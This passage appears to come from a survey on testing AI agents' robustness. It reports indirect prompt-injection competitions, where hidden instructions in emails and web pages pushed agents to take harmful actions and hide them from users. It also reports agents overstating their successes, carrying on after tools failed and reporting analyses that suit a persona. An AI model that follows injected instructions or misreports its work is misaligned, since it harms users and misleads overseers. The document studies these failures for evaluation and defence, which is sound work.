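People can also carry out an adversarial search. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents by inserting instructions into emails, web pages, files and other content that the agents read. An attack usually counted as a success only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal it in its reply to the user. About 3% of some 272,000 attempts succeeded.

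Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust of the 13 models, with 0.5% of attack attempts succeeding, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least robust, with 8.5%. Yet attackers succeeded at least once against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. A shop that looked only at the 0.5% rate could badly underestimate what a persistent attacker might achieve.

Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario. If each attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of succeeding, attackers would have broken about 30 scenarios instead of 13. The model was probably much weaker in some scenarios than in others, although people may also have spread their attempts unevenly.

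A later model showed a similar pattern. According to VentureBeat, the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) gives a success rate of 17.8% for a single attempt to attack an agent that used a graphical interface without safeguards, and 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would almost always have succeeded within 30 attempts.

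How researchers select the attacks can change the result even more. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes an earlier competition in which about 3% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. The researchers used these data to build a benchmark of difficult cases, on which attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time.

These percentages don't predict how often attacks will succeed in the real world. Dziemian and colleagues let participants see the conversation and know exactly which action to aim for, information real attackers often don't have. The researchers call their results an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. No attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 24 scenarios, but that doesn't prove it was safe in them, since a better attacker might have succeeded.

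Anthropic describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external benchmark of inserted instructions. But a good score against known attacks is weaker evidence of robustness than withstanding a new search for attacks. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), stresses that security tests have to keep changing because attackers adapt to each new defence.

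### What a robustness certificate covers

When a search fails, a better search might still succeed. Certified robustness rules this out for a limited set of changes. *CluCERT* (2025) defines it as a mathematically provable guarantee that a model's predictions stay consistent within a defined range of changes. Like an invariance relation, it guarantees consistency but not correctness.

Such guarantees are hard to make for text. A tester can limit how far a number moves, but there is no natural way to measure the distance between two tool descriptions. Researchers have therefore mostly certified small parts of an agent system where they can list or measure the possible changes.

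*CAGE* (Delattre, Wang and Cao, 2026) certifies the decision to allow an action after a tool has returned a record. In the paper's example, an agent wants to approve a transaction. The record contains a risk score of 0.46, which is labelled as coming from a credit check with a limit of 0.60. However, the label may be out of date, and the score may come from a sanctions check with a limit of 0.52. The true score may also be up to 0.10 higher.

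| What is wrong with the record | Highest possible score | Limit | Safe to approve? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.46 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Score | 0.56 | 0.60 | Yes |
| Label | 0.46 | 0.52 | Yes |
| Score and label | 0.56 | 0.52 | No |

Separate certificates for the score and the label would both pass, but approval could still be unsafe. CAGE avoids this by listing every label the record might have and checking the whole range of scores under each. It allows an action a only if

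Safe(z′, a) = 1 for every z′ in B

where B contains every record that the true one might be. Here it would send the transaction to a person for review. This has a cost, because the label and the score may well have been right.

The certificate covers the decision to allow the action. It does not cover the behaviour of the agent that proposed the action, forged records, hacked services or errors larger than the stated limits. If the approval rules exist as a program, CAGE can certify the rules themselves. Otherwise it certifies a model trained to imitate them, and the guarantee applies to the actual rules only to the extent that the model imitates them accurately.

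*SMSR* (2026) offers a certified defence for an agent's long-term memory, assuming an attacker controls a limited number of the entries the agent might retrieve. It builds on randomised ablation, an older technique that makes many predictions, each from a random part of the input. Suppose a system has ten memory entries and takes a vote over answers that each use two of them. An attacker who controls one entry can affect only the 20% of pairs that include it. If more than 70% of the original votes agree on an answer, that answer keeps a majority whatever the attacker writes.

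Yeon and colleagues use "certificate" in a different sense. Their 20% is an upper bound, calculated with 95% confidence from 1,000 trials, on the agent's average success rate across the misleading tools that their generator produces. It therefore certifies that the agent is fragile under those conditions. A low upper bound can show that a system isn't ready, but a high one wouldn't guarantee safety, because the true success rate could be anywhere below it.

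### Variants, adversarial search and counterfactuals compared

Counterfactual evaluation, which asks what the same run would have done if one thing had been different, involves neither an average nor a worst case. The three methods compare as follows:

| | Environment variants | Adversarial search | Counterfactual evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question asked | How much does changing this incidental feature affect the agent on average? | How much damage can any allowed change do? | Would this particular run have ended differently? |
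| What is held fixed | The task and the way of generating variants | The task and the set of allowed changes | Everything the change doesn't affect, including the random choices |
| Cost | Often hundreds of runs per condition | Often thousands of runs, plus new runs and manual checks on the worst cases | Few runs, but access to the sampler's noise and a good simulator of the environment |
| Typical false conclusion | "The average drop is small, so no change can do much harm." | "This change breaks the agent, so the agent normally relies on that feature." | "The phrase changed this run, so it usually matters." |

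## Results on web pages, phone screens and tools

Agents that use websites and phone apps have to find the right button on screens whose colours, layout and contents keep changing. But in most benchmarks, a task starts from the same screen every time. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) showed in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that such tests may measure very little. For each task, they recorded the clicks and keystrokes of one successful run by a leading model, then replayed them with a small script that did not read the screen.

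On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the script succeeded 71.1% of the time and the model 70.6%. On MobileWorld, a phone benchmark, the script succeeded 41.5% of the time and the model 32.7%. The script can beat the model because it keeps only successful attempts. If a model solves a task half of the time and gets three attempts, it has a 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% chance of producing at least one success to record, and the recording then works every time.

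The researchers also built DigiWorld, a set of 15 phone apps whose data, visual theme and starting screen vary between runs. The script succeeded 6.9% of the time there, and the model 45.7%. Because the variation is incidental to the tasks, the script's low success rate shows that it depended on a fixed screen. The model does more than replay memorised clicks, but this comparison can't show how much the variation lowered the model's success rate, because the tasks also differ from those in the other benchmarks.

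### Changes in how a page looks

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) kept the tasks the same and changed the apps. Seven agents tried 15 simple tasks, such as adding an item to a to-do list, in eight versions of six apps. Kimi-VL-3B, a small open model, succeeded in 63% of runs in the app version where it did best and 4% in the one where it did worst, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

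Some of the changes, such as a dark theme, were incidental, but one version contained misleading descriptions and another contained adversarial text, which makes those two closer to attacks. A range from best to worst therefore doesn't show how much incidental changes matter on their own.

*StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates the kinds of change more clearly. It has 149 tasks on ten websites built for the study, including a shop, a calendar and an email service. It divides each interaction into three stages: the agent observes the page (perception), the agent decides what to do (action selection), and the website carries out the action (execution). Each task has a clean version and six changed versions, two for each stage, all with the same instructions.

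The agents saw screenshots and the page's HTML code, and had up to 100 steps. A script checked whether they had reached certain milestones, such as opening the right page or filling in a form correctly. These are the averages for eight models:

| Version | Kind of change | Checkpoints passed | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | – | 53.9% | 62 |
| Text resized, elements rotated or moved | Incidental | 45.8% | 64 |
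| Decoys and split-up text in the HTML | Mostly incidental | 49.8% | 64 |
| Actions fail at random, with a probability of 35% | Fault | 46.1% | 67 |
| Pop-ups interrupt the task | Fault | 43.0% | 73 |
| Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | New rule | 31.3% | 87 |
| Some buttons need a double click, without notice | New rule | 26.2% | 91 |

(The clean average comes from the results for each model. The paper's text gives 54.3%.)

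The visual changes lowered scores by 8 points and the HTML changes by 4. Both drops are probably real, because all eight models did worse in both versions. If a change had no effect, each model would be about as likely to improve as to do worse, and all eight would do worse only about once in 256 times.

Graduate students completed every task in both the clean and altered versions, and needed no more steps in the altered one. This suggests that the visual changes didn't make the tasks harder for a competent person, so the agents' drop in performance is fair evidence of a hidden dependency. Their results are a weaker check on the HTML changes, because an agent that reads the code has to sort through decoys that a person never sees.

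### Faults and new rules

When actions fail at random, the right response is to notice and try again. If 35% of attempts fail, an action takes an average of 1 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 1.5 attempts to succeed. The students' steps rose about as predicted, from 7.0 to 10.3, but the agents' rose only from 62 to 67. The limit of 100 steps explains part of the difference, but the agents may also have missed many of the failures. They were generally poor judges of their own results, and under some changes to the environment they claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had.

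The double-click versions change which action is correct, so they are directional tests rather than invariance tests. The large losses show that agents are bad at learning a new rule, even when the page states it. In 96% of runs with the unannounced rule, the agent took the same action at least twice in a row, compared with 58% in the clean version. In the worst case, it took the same action 92 times. Many agents were close to the step limit, so some might have succeeded with more steps.

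The average loss across all six changed versions is about 13.5 points. The double-click rules account for 62% of it, and the two mostly incidental changes for only 15%. Someone who saw only the average could easily greatly overestimate the damage from incidental changes.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RealGUINoise*, tested a wider range of disturbances on more platforms. Their benchmark has 172 web tasks on copies of real sites, such as Google and Amazon, and 35 phone tasks in Android apps. Five agents attempted the web tasks and two attempted the phone tasks. The 42 types of disturbance fall into four groups, which reduced the number of solved tasks by different amounts:

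| Group | What it affects | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | How the interface looks | 16.0% |
| Behavioural | How it responds to actions | 23.1% |
| Logical | What it seems to mean, through misleading or contradictory content | 26.7% |
| Temporal | When information appears, through delays and interruptions | 35.3% |

Visual disturbances are the closest to incidental changes, although they include overlays that can cover part of the screen. Blurring the page and turning it grey had almost no effect. Temporal disturbances are mostly faults or interruptions. When these were incoming calls and notifications, the phone agents solved none of the affected tasks. With 35 phone tasks and seven types of phone disturbance, however, that result is based on about five tasks per type. The logical and behavioural groups include deceptive content and altered controls, which a careful person might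 also have to think about.

A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts, which understates the drop in performance. For instance, the best web agent, Self-Operating Computer, fell from 85.6% to 71.4%, a relative loss of 17%. If all tasks were equally hard, its single-attempt success rate would have fallen from about 48% to 34%, a relative loss of 28%. A user who asks an agent to book a table would care more about the single-attempt rate.

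The disturbances also made agents less safe. Claude Computer Use avoided unsafe actions and consequences in 98.6% of clean runs but only 78.6% of disturbed ones. For AppAgent, a phone agent, the rate fell from 100% to 54.3%.

Even when an agent succeeded both with and without a disturbance, its two runs differed by 0.81 edits (added, removed or replaced steps) per step of the undisturbed run. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that disturbances redirect agents. But some of that difference is ordinary variation between runs, which could be measured by comparing two undisturbed runs.

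### The same task on different people's phones

Some apps' content will always differ from user to user. An agent should be able to find a given video whether the user's video app is full of cooking or football. Park, Shim and Gong (2026), in *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, simulated ten users with different interests and filled ten phone apps with content to match, while keeping the apps' structure the same. Six open models, with 7 to 30 billion parameters, each attempted 120 tasks per user.

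In half of the tasks, the target was the same for every user, such as a post that appeared in everyone's feed, and the rest of the feed was incidental. In the other half, the target came from the user's own content, so the task differed between users.

The models succeeded in 50.0% of runs on average, with rates for individual users ranging from 43.8% to 53.1%. The gap between the highest and lowest user rates was 13.6 points for personal targets and 6.9 points for shared ones. Shared targets give the cleaner comparison, but their gap could be due to chance. Each user's rate comes from 360 runs (60 tasks with each of six models), so its standard error is up to 2.6 points. If the ten users did not really differ, their highest and lowest rates would still typically be up to 8 points apart. Running each task several times for each user would show whether the same users always have lower success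 rates.

Park and colleagues also report that a model succeeded for all ten users on only 17% to 26% of tasks. As in the ten-round test of tool selection, an 85% chance of success each time is enough to produce a figure this low. Comparing it with the result of ten runs on the same phone would help show whether the differences between users matter.

The main finding is that agents' completion rate was about 12 points lower for steps in personalised parts of the screen than for steps in parts that look the same for everyone. However, the two groups contain different steps, and picking one post out of twenty is harder than pressing a menu button, whoever owns the phone. To isolate the effect of personalisation, a tester would have to compare the same step with different surrounding content.

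The individual failures are more informative because they show that surrounding content can mislead an agent, although the experiment doesn't show how often. In one, the agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling down to the right one. In another, the right video was already visible, but the agent chose a different one from the same list.

Training a small Qwen model on several users' phones raised its success rate on new users' phones from 55.1% to 64.5%. The model attempted the same tasks on different users' phones and was rewarded for completing the personalised steps. Training with eight users instead of one added 9 to 10 points. This resembles the CoinRun result, where moving the coin during training taught the agent to look for it.

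### Confusing users and unreliable tools

Many agents get no screen input and work only from messages and tool results. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added noise to both. Noisy users give ambiguous or contradictory instructions, drift off topic or add irrelevant details. Noisy tools fail, leave out data, return false information or surround the answer with irrelevant material.

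A language model writes the noise, following a prompt θ. The researchers searched for the prompt that most harmed a strong reference agent (they give OpenAI's o3 as an example):

θ* = the θ that causes the largest drop in performance, provided the task stays solvable

Every model was then tested with the same prompt. The search was adversarial, so the losses are probably larger than ordinary noise would cause.

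A change to the environment can alter a task even if the task stays solvable. In *ToolRobustBench*, for example, the right response to a contradictory request may be to ask a question.

Across 24 models, noise reduced success by about a fifth. These are some of the success rates on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, in percent:

| Model | Original | User noise | Tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 53 | 46 | 28 |
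| GPT-4.1 | 56 | 50 | 30 |
| o3 | 70 | 68 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with thinking | 73 | 65 | 57 |
| GPT-5.2 | 81 | 72 | 61 |
| Qwen3-Max, with thinking | 87 | 78 | 56 |

Qwen3-Max was the best model without noise but fell behind GPT-5.2, o3 and Claude when the tools were noisy.

The most harmful user noise was contradictory instructions, which change the task, and the most harmful tool noise was failed calls, which are faults. Clutter added to tool results, the tool change closest to an incidental one, did relatively little harm. Most of the performance loss on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about hidden dependencies.

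Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning at length before acting does not make models more robust, because models that do so tend to treat noise as a meaningful clue. Their results for individual models are more mixed. With noisy tools, the models that used extended reasoning lost an average of 31% of their successes on τ²-bench, compared with 38% for the others. The models that used extended reasoning also lost less on VitaBench, another set of interactive tasks, but more on search tasks.

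### Agents that keep using a broken tool

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) test agents on ToolBench-X, a set of 1,106 tasks in which tools have faults but agents can still reach the right answer. For example, a service may time out, or the documentation may give an old name for a field. The best of 12 models, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3% of the tasks. On a sample of 200 tasks, five models scored roughly 35 to 50 points lower with the faults than with working tools.

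After a failed call, the agents most often tried the same tool again, in 44% to 76% of cases depending on the model. Retrying makes sense after a timeout but not when the request uses an outdated field name. To find out whether the agents couldn't recover or didn't understand the problem, the researchers gave them another chance at the tasks they had failed. Ten extra rounds raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 points, compared with 25.5 to 35.5 points for a short explanation of the fault. Most of the loss therefore came from failing to recognise what was wrong.

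*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) studied what happens when a tool that used to work stops working. The test is based on a psychological experiment in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. An agent handles 90 scheduling requests in one session. It has three groups of calendar tools, which do the same job under different names, but only one group works at any time. Calls to the others return a failure message.

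Group A works for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. The session then splits into three copies. In one, B keeps working, which serves as a control. In another, A works again, and in the third, group C works for the first time. Because all three copies continue from the same saved state, a consistent difference between them must come from the change of tools. These are the percentages of the next 25 requests that each agent completed, averaged over 16 sessions:

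| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

Claude Opus 4.8 completed 99% of requests when C took over, though in only six runs.

The change is a fault, but a working replacement was always available, so the losses show that agents often failed to look for one. What had worked earlier in the session also mattered. MiMo easily went back to group A but often never tried group C. In one session, DeepSeek had used only group A from the start. When the calls failed, it wrote "All failed," took a meeting time from a time-zone tool and drafted the email anyway. It did much the same for all 25 requests.

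Ye fixed this in some models by telling the agents to reuse whichever tool had just worked and to switch groups after a failure. When C was the working group, the share of turns in which the agent failed to use it fell from 18% to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 36% to zero for DeepSeek. It fell only from 61% to 52% for Gemini, and rose from 34% to 44% for MiMo. A clearer error message, which said the tool was temporarily unavailable, made little difference to GPT-5.5 or DeepSeek, but Ye tried it in only a few sessions.

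### Whether newer models lose less

There is some sign that newer models cope better with changed environments, but the improvement isn't steady. On τ²-bench, noisy tools reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's successes by 47%, GPT-4.1's by 46% and GPT-5.2's by only 25%. But o3, which is older than GPT-5.2, lost 19%. On StressWeb, o4-mini, also older than GPT-5.2, had the highest score in the clean version and in five of the six changed versions. The visual changes lowered the scores of o4-mini and GPT-5.2 by about 6.5 points each.

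On ToolBench-X, GPT-5.4 solved 45.3% of tasks and the much older GPT-4o solved 35.9%. Part of that gap may reflect general ability rather than better handling of faults. Model size made little difference in the phone study, where Qwen models with 8 and 30 billion parameters both succeeded about 48% of the time.

The newest models in these experiments are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, though their developers have since released stronger ones. These two handled the changing calendar tools best, but a strong model doesn't make every agent robust, and the scaffold can evidently matter a great deal too. Four of the five web agents in RealGUINoise used GPT-5.5, and under the disturbances OpenManus solved 14% fewer tasks and WebVoyager 43% fewer.

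## Long and open-ended tasks

Most of the tasks so far were short, and a program could check their results. Agents also do work that takes hours or days and has no single right answer. For example, the shop might ask an agent to research the market for electric kettles and write a ten-page report recommending whether to launch its own brand.

To test for hidden dependencies in such work, a tester has to know what counts as the same result, restore the starting state, and repeat the runs without too much time or expense. The judge's errors also have to be small compared with the effect the tester is looking for. All four requirements are hard to meet with the kettle report.

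### An invariance relation for a market report

The agent works partly from a spreadsheet of the shop's sales, with one row per month. A variant of the spreadsheet has one column per month instead. A competent analyst would write the same report from either version, but it's hard to define "the same" for a report.

It can't mean the same words, because two reports from the same spreadsheet would differ too. The tester could require the same recommendation. But if the decision is a close one, the agent might recommend a launch in 60% of runs whatever the layout, and two runs would then disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. The relation therefore has to compare rates over many runs:

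P(recommends launch | original layout) = P(recommends launch | new layout)

This covers only one sentence of the report. The agent could keep the recommendation and leave out the largest competitor, so the tester needs relations for other parts as well:

| Part of the report | What should stay the same | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's kettle sales | The figure | A program |
| Main competitors | How often each brand appears | A program with a list of brands |
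| Recommendation | The share of reports in favour of a launch | A program, if the report ends with a fixed phrase |
| Quality of the argument | The average rating | A person or a model |

The parts of a long task that are easiest to check are usually the least open-ended. Even careful analysts disagree about the rest. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a study in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees gave more red cards to darker-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not.

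Bertran and colleagues gave those data and two other datasets to AI agents, each with a fixed hypothesis and a fixed quantity to estimate. They did almost 5,000 runs, and an AI auditor rejected about a third of them as flawed. The remaining runs still often reached opposite conclusions.

### Restoring the starting point

The tester can reset the refund agent's database between runs, but the market-report agent also has running programs, half-finished notes and an open browser to reset. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), two well-known scaffolds, SWE-agent and OpenHands, undo an agent's changes with the version-control tool Git. This restores the files but not the running programs, which may still hold data from the abandoned attempt.

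Other tools restore more. *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out* (2026) saves a browser's memory along with its files, so that several runs can continue from the same page. *Planarian* (2026) also restores remote services that an agent has changed, even those that can't save their own state. But when an agent does market research on live websites, no tool can bring back last week's prices and search results unless the tester recorded them.

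Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to build clean comparison pairs on live websites, where the two cases differed only in whether the agent chose a real page element or an invented one. The agent was a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which often tried to use buttons and search boxes that weren't on the page (32.6% of its 2,071 actions). To make the pairs, they took steps where the agent had chosen a real element and removed that element from the list of options. The agent then invented one in only 38% of cases, and the two runs were no longer comparable after a single step. They conclude that clean pairs are rarely possible in realistic settings.

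However, they wanted to compare the model's internal computations, which requires two nearly identical prompts. A tester who compares success rates only needs the runs to start from the same point, and they can differ afterwards. The result is therefore mainly evidence against comparing single runs step by step.

The same study also found that in half of the valid steps, the agent had used the same element earlier. Garbling the list of options didn't change its choice in those steps because it could recover the element from its own history. The longer an agent works, the more copies of a cue its notes and history may contain, so changing the original may have no visible effect.

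### SWE-Shift: one run continued in two ways

Saving an agent's state partway through a task allows a controlled comparison. *SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents this way. The agent starts work on a software issue, and after a set number of actions the system saves its history, files, tools and settings. The agent then continues from that state twice, once with nothing changed (Clean) and once with a change relevant to the task that it has to take into account (Shifted).

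In one Django task, a collaborator added a function that controls when certain database operations can be combined. The agent used the function at first but removed it while fixing the original bug. All 39 of the original tests passed, but the run failed because the collaborator's work was gone.

Huang and colleagues use 120 scenarios, ten for each of 12 kinds of change, such as edits by other people, expired tool sessions, revised goals and out-of-date test results. They checked that the agent would fail if it ignored the change and that at least one solution remained possible with its own tools. Each change can occur at any of nine points, spaced from 10% to 90% of the way through the part of a reference solution that doesn't yet depend on the change. This gives 1,080 pairs of continuations for each of 17 agent systems.

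Let C be 1 if the Clean continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise, and let S be the same for the Shifted one. Then

paired success = C × S

retention = (sum of C × S) ÷ (sum of C)

Paired success is 1 only if both continuations succeed. Retention is the share of Clean successes that the agent also achieves after the change. (The published paired rate also gives credit if the agent had finished the task before the change was due, and both measures give equal weight to the 12 kinds of change.) These are some of the results, in percent:

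| System | Clean | Shifted | Paired success | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35 | 24.79 | 20.34 | 30.20 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01 | 18.33 | 16.88 | 26.02 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76 | 16.09 | 14.78 | 26.54 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 20.50 | 7.97 | 7.10 | 34.63 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 11.23 | 1.16 | 0.90 | 6.02 |

All 17 systems did worse after the change, but its timing affected them differently. GPT-6 Astra's paired success was 20 points lower for the three latest changes than for the three earliest, while GLM-5.3-Flash's was 3 points higher. Timing is measured by the number of actions the agent has taken, so two agents may have been at quite different stages of the task when the same change arrived.

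### What the drop measures

Every change in SWE-Shift is relevant to the task, so a competent programmer would have to act differently too. These are directional tests, like the web pages whose buttons were changed to need a double click. They measure how well agents adapt, so the drop is not evidence of hidden dependencies.

The Shifted continuations also had to pass more checks. Besides finishing the task and preserving other people's work, the agent had to look at the current state after the change before editing anything, and look again after its last edit. In one scikit-learn case, the agent passed the original task checks but failed partly because it hadn't looked again. The requirement is reasonable, but some of the drop may come from stricter marking. Scoring both continuations on only the checks they share would show how much.

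Huang and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these results, but chance can't explain a drop as large as GPT-6 Astra's. For every 100 pairs, its rates imply these outcomes:

| | Shifted succeeds | Shifted fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clean succeeds | 20.3 | 47.0 |
| Clean fails | 4.5 | 28.2 |

Success in Clean alone was ten times as common as success in Shifted alone. If only luck separated the two continuations, these outcomes would be about equally common. The pairs aren't independent, since all the scenarios come from 23 snapshots of software projects. But even if they carried no more information than 23 independent pairs, the standard error of the 42.6-point drop would be about 12 points. The small differences between systems are less certain. Without confidence intervals, it isn't clear that Claude Opus 5's retention of 26.5% is better than Claude Fable 5.1's 26.0%.

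Retention also needs a reference value, because an agent wouldn't repeat all of its Clean successes even if nothing changed. A retention of 30% is a smaller drop from a reference of 70% than from one of 95%. In *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, two agents repeated their tasks with new random noise and solved 49 of the 70 cases (70%) that they had solved the first time. Continuations that share the first part of a run would probably agree more often, but the only way to find out is to run a second Clean continuation.

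All 17 systems had zero paired success on two kinds of change, expired tool sessions and out-of-date evidence. The reference solutions passed, so the tasks were possible. But the zeros don't show which system came closest, and paired success is also zero when an agent fails without the change. GPT-5.6 Sol failed both with and without the change in all four audited cases from these two groups, so part of the difficulty may lie in the original tasks or their checks.

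A further experiment on five systems came closer to finding a cause. The researchers first told the agent that something had changed, then also let it refresh its view of the current state, and finally also removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised paired success by 6 to 9 points. Removing the old conversation added the most in four of the five systems, which suggests that agents rely too much on what they read earlier. Giving agents more tokens helped less, and made almost no difference beyond four million tokens per continuation, four times the normal limit.

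### Forks with incidental changes

The same method could test for hidden dependencies if the change were incidental. Halfway through the market report, the tester could save the agent's state and continue from it three times, twice with nothing changed and once with the sales spreadsheet in its new layout. The tester would then apply the same checks to all three results. The two unchanged runs would show how much the results vary by chance, and any further difference would come from the layout.

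*SpecPath* (2026) applies an invariance relation to coding agents, though without forks. It gives an agent the same final requirements either directly or through a series of revisions, keeping the code, tests and budget the same. Over five tasks and 14 agent configurations, average accuracy hardly changed. But in 35 of 100 groups of runs where the agent succeeded with the direct version, it failed with at least one equivalent series of revisions.

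Chance alone could produce a figure like that, as with the ten phone users. An agent with a 90% chance of succeeding on each of four histories would fail at least one about 34% of the time. Running the direct version as many times as the revised ones would show whether the revisions matter.

### Relations on parts of the result

A relation can also cover the part of a report that a change should leave alone. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-shot Writing*, asked five research agents to revise their reports. Some requests concerned only the format, such as adding bullet points or a short summary, so the content should have survived. Each question came with a list of points that a good report should cover, and a model judge gave the report 0, 0.5 or 1 for each. The researchers then calculated

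break rate = points whose score fell ÷ points that scored above 0 before

After format requests, the average break rate was between 14% and 28%, depending on the agent. The overall coverage score also fell by 1 to 16 points for all five agents on all three sets of questions, so the agents were losing content. Inconsistent scoring by the judge would produce some breaks even if the report hadn't changed, but it would also raise some scores. The agents' models are now fairly old (one was OpenAI's o4-mini), so newer agents may do better.

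A tester could use the same measure for the kettle report. If the list of points includes "names the largest competitor" and "gives last year's sales", the report should score the same on average for both spreadsheet layouts. This is probably the most useful remedy for open-ended work, because it replaces one vague comparison with many narrow ones. It can't detect changes in anything that isn't on the list.

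### Measuring the judge's error first

For the quality of an argument, the tester needs a person or a model to judge. A judge's random mistakes make real effects look smaller. Suppose it accepts a good report with probability a and rejects a bad one with probability b. Then

observed difference = (a + b − 1) × true difference

Suppose a grader correctly labels 80% of good reports and 80% of bad ones. If the true share of good reports falls from 80% to 70%, the share the grader marks as good falls only from 68% to 62%. By the usual sample-size formula, detecting that smaller drop takes about 990 runs per condition, instead of the 290 needed with an error-free grader.

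The tester can measure how much the judge's scores vary at random by having it score the same runs several times. *MM-ToolSandbox* (2026), which tests agents that work with images and tools, did this for Kimi 2.6. The success rate had a standard deviation of 0.79 points when the judge rescored identical runs, and 0.70 points when the agent redid the tasks. Both figures come from only three repeats, but they suggest the judge caused much of the variation.

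Repetition doesn't remove errors that a judge makes every time. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), two model judges of literature reviews agreed with each other on more than 70% of comparisons, even on qualities where they agreed poorly with experts. Both may have favoured polished writing over well-supported claims. Such a bias cancels out if it affects both versions equally. But if the new spreadsheet layout led the agent to include more tables, a judge that favours tables could rate the argument higher even if it hadn't improved.

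A judge's measured agreement with people also depends on which people the tester compares it with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries that both experts and crowdworkers had rated. One model's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings and only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Experts may also disagree with each other about research reports. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts chose the same report from a pair 58% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. A model judge agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time, but there were only ten pairs.

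Narrow questions seem to work better. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people reviewed the scores a model gave research reports on 254 specific criteria and found 97.5% of them reasonable. However, they saw the model's reasoning first, which probably made them more likely to agree.

Before testing the layout, the tester could give the judge pairs of reports from baseline runs without saying that both reports in each pair came from the same layout. If the judge finds an important difference in 30% of those pairs, and in 35% of pairs with one report from each layout, only the extra 5 points could come from the layout.

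### Relations on actions and effort

What the agent did is often easier to compare than what it wrote. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, define measures for this. One compares how often each kind of action occurs. Another compares the order of actions by counting the edits that turn one sequence into the other and dividing by the length of the longer sequence. For example, "search, read, read, write" becomes "search, read, write" with one deletion, so the distance is 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25. For effort, they use

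consistency = exp(−average of σ/μ)

where σ is the standard deviation and μ the mean of the cost, time or number of calls. If each varies by 20% of its mean, the score is e^(−0.2) ≈ 0.82.

These measures describe variation between identical runs. To test the effect of the spreadsheet layout, the tester would check whether runs with different layouts differ more from each other than baseline runs do. A difference isn't necessarily a fault. Rabanser and colleagues note that following the same path each time may be undesirable in open-ended creative work, and a good analyst might research the kettle market in several ways.

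Agents' actions can still show where a difference begins. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) gave data-analysis agents personas with opposing beliefs. The agents gradually explored different analyses, then tended to report the ones that suited their persona. The final reports alone would have shown that the agents disagreed, but not that the disagreement arose both in which analyses they explored and in which they chose to report.

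Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, come close to an invariance test of research work. They replaced a research agent's web search with a fixed collection of documents for and against a claim, and changed only whether the supporting or the opposing documents came first. Each document had a score from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The average score of the first two documents the agent read differed by 0.58 between the two orders, out of a possible 2. Both runs in a pair started from the same state and used the same random numbers to choose documents, so chance should explain little of this. By the fourth search, the two runs' queries differed in 64% of pairs.

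A search engine's ranking is normally informative, though, so a person with time for only two documents would start at the top too. The order is incidental only if the agent has time to read widely. Xiao and colleagues also measured what the agent read, not what it concluded, so an agent that noticed its sources were one-sided could still have written a balanced report.

### Simulated research with a known answer

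In a simulation, the tester can restore any state and may also know the correct answer. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave agents 700 months of artificial investment returns and eight series that might help predict them. The agents analysed the data, built a forecasting model and stated whether it would beat the historical average. In some datasets nothing predicted the returns, so any signal an agent reported would be false.

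Each agent worked on the same 160 datasets under three sets of instructions. One was neutral, and the others added a sentence about earlier research, either that it pointed to a real signal or that success was very unlikely. These are the percentages of runs in which the agent said its model would win:

| Model | Discouraging sentence | Neutral | Encouraging sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 32 | 46 | 61 |
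| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19 | 38 | 59 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 34 | 68 | 87 |

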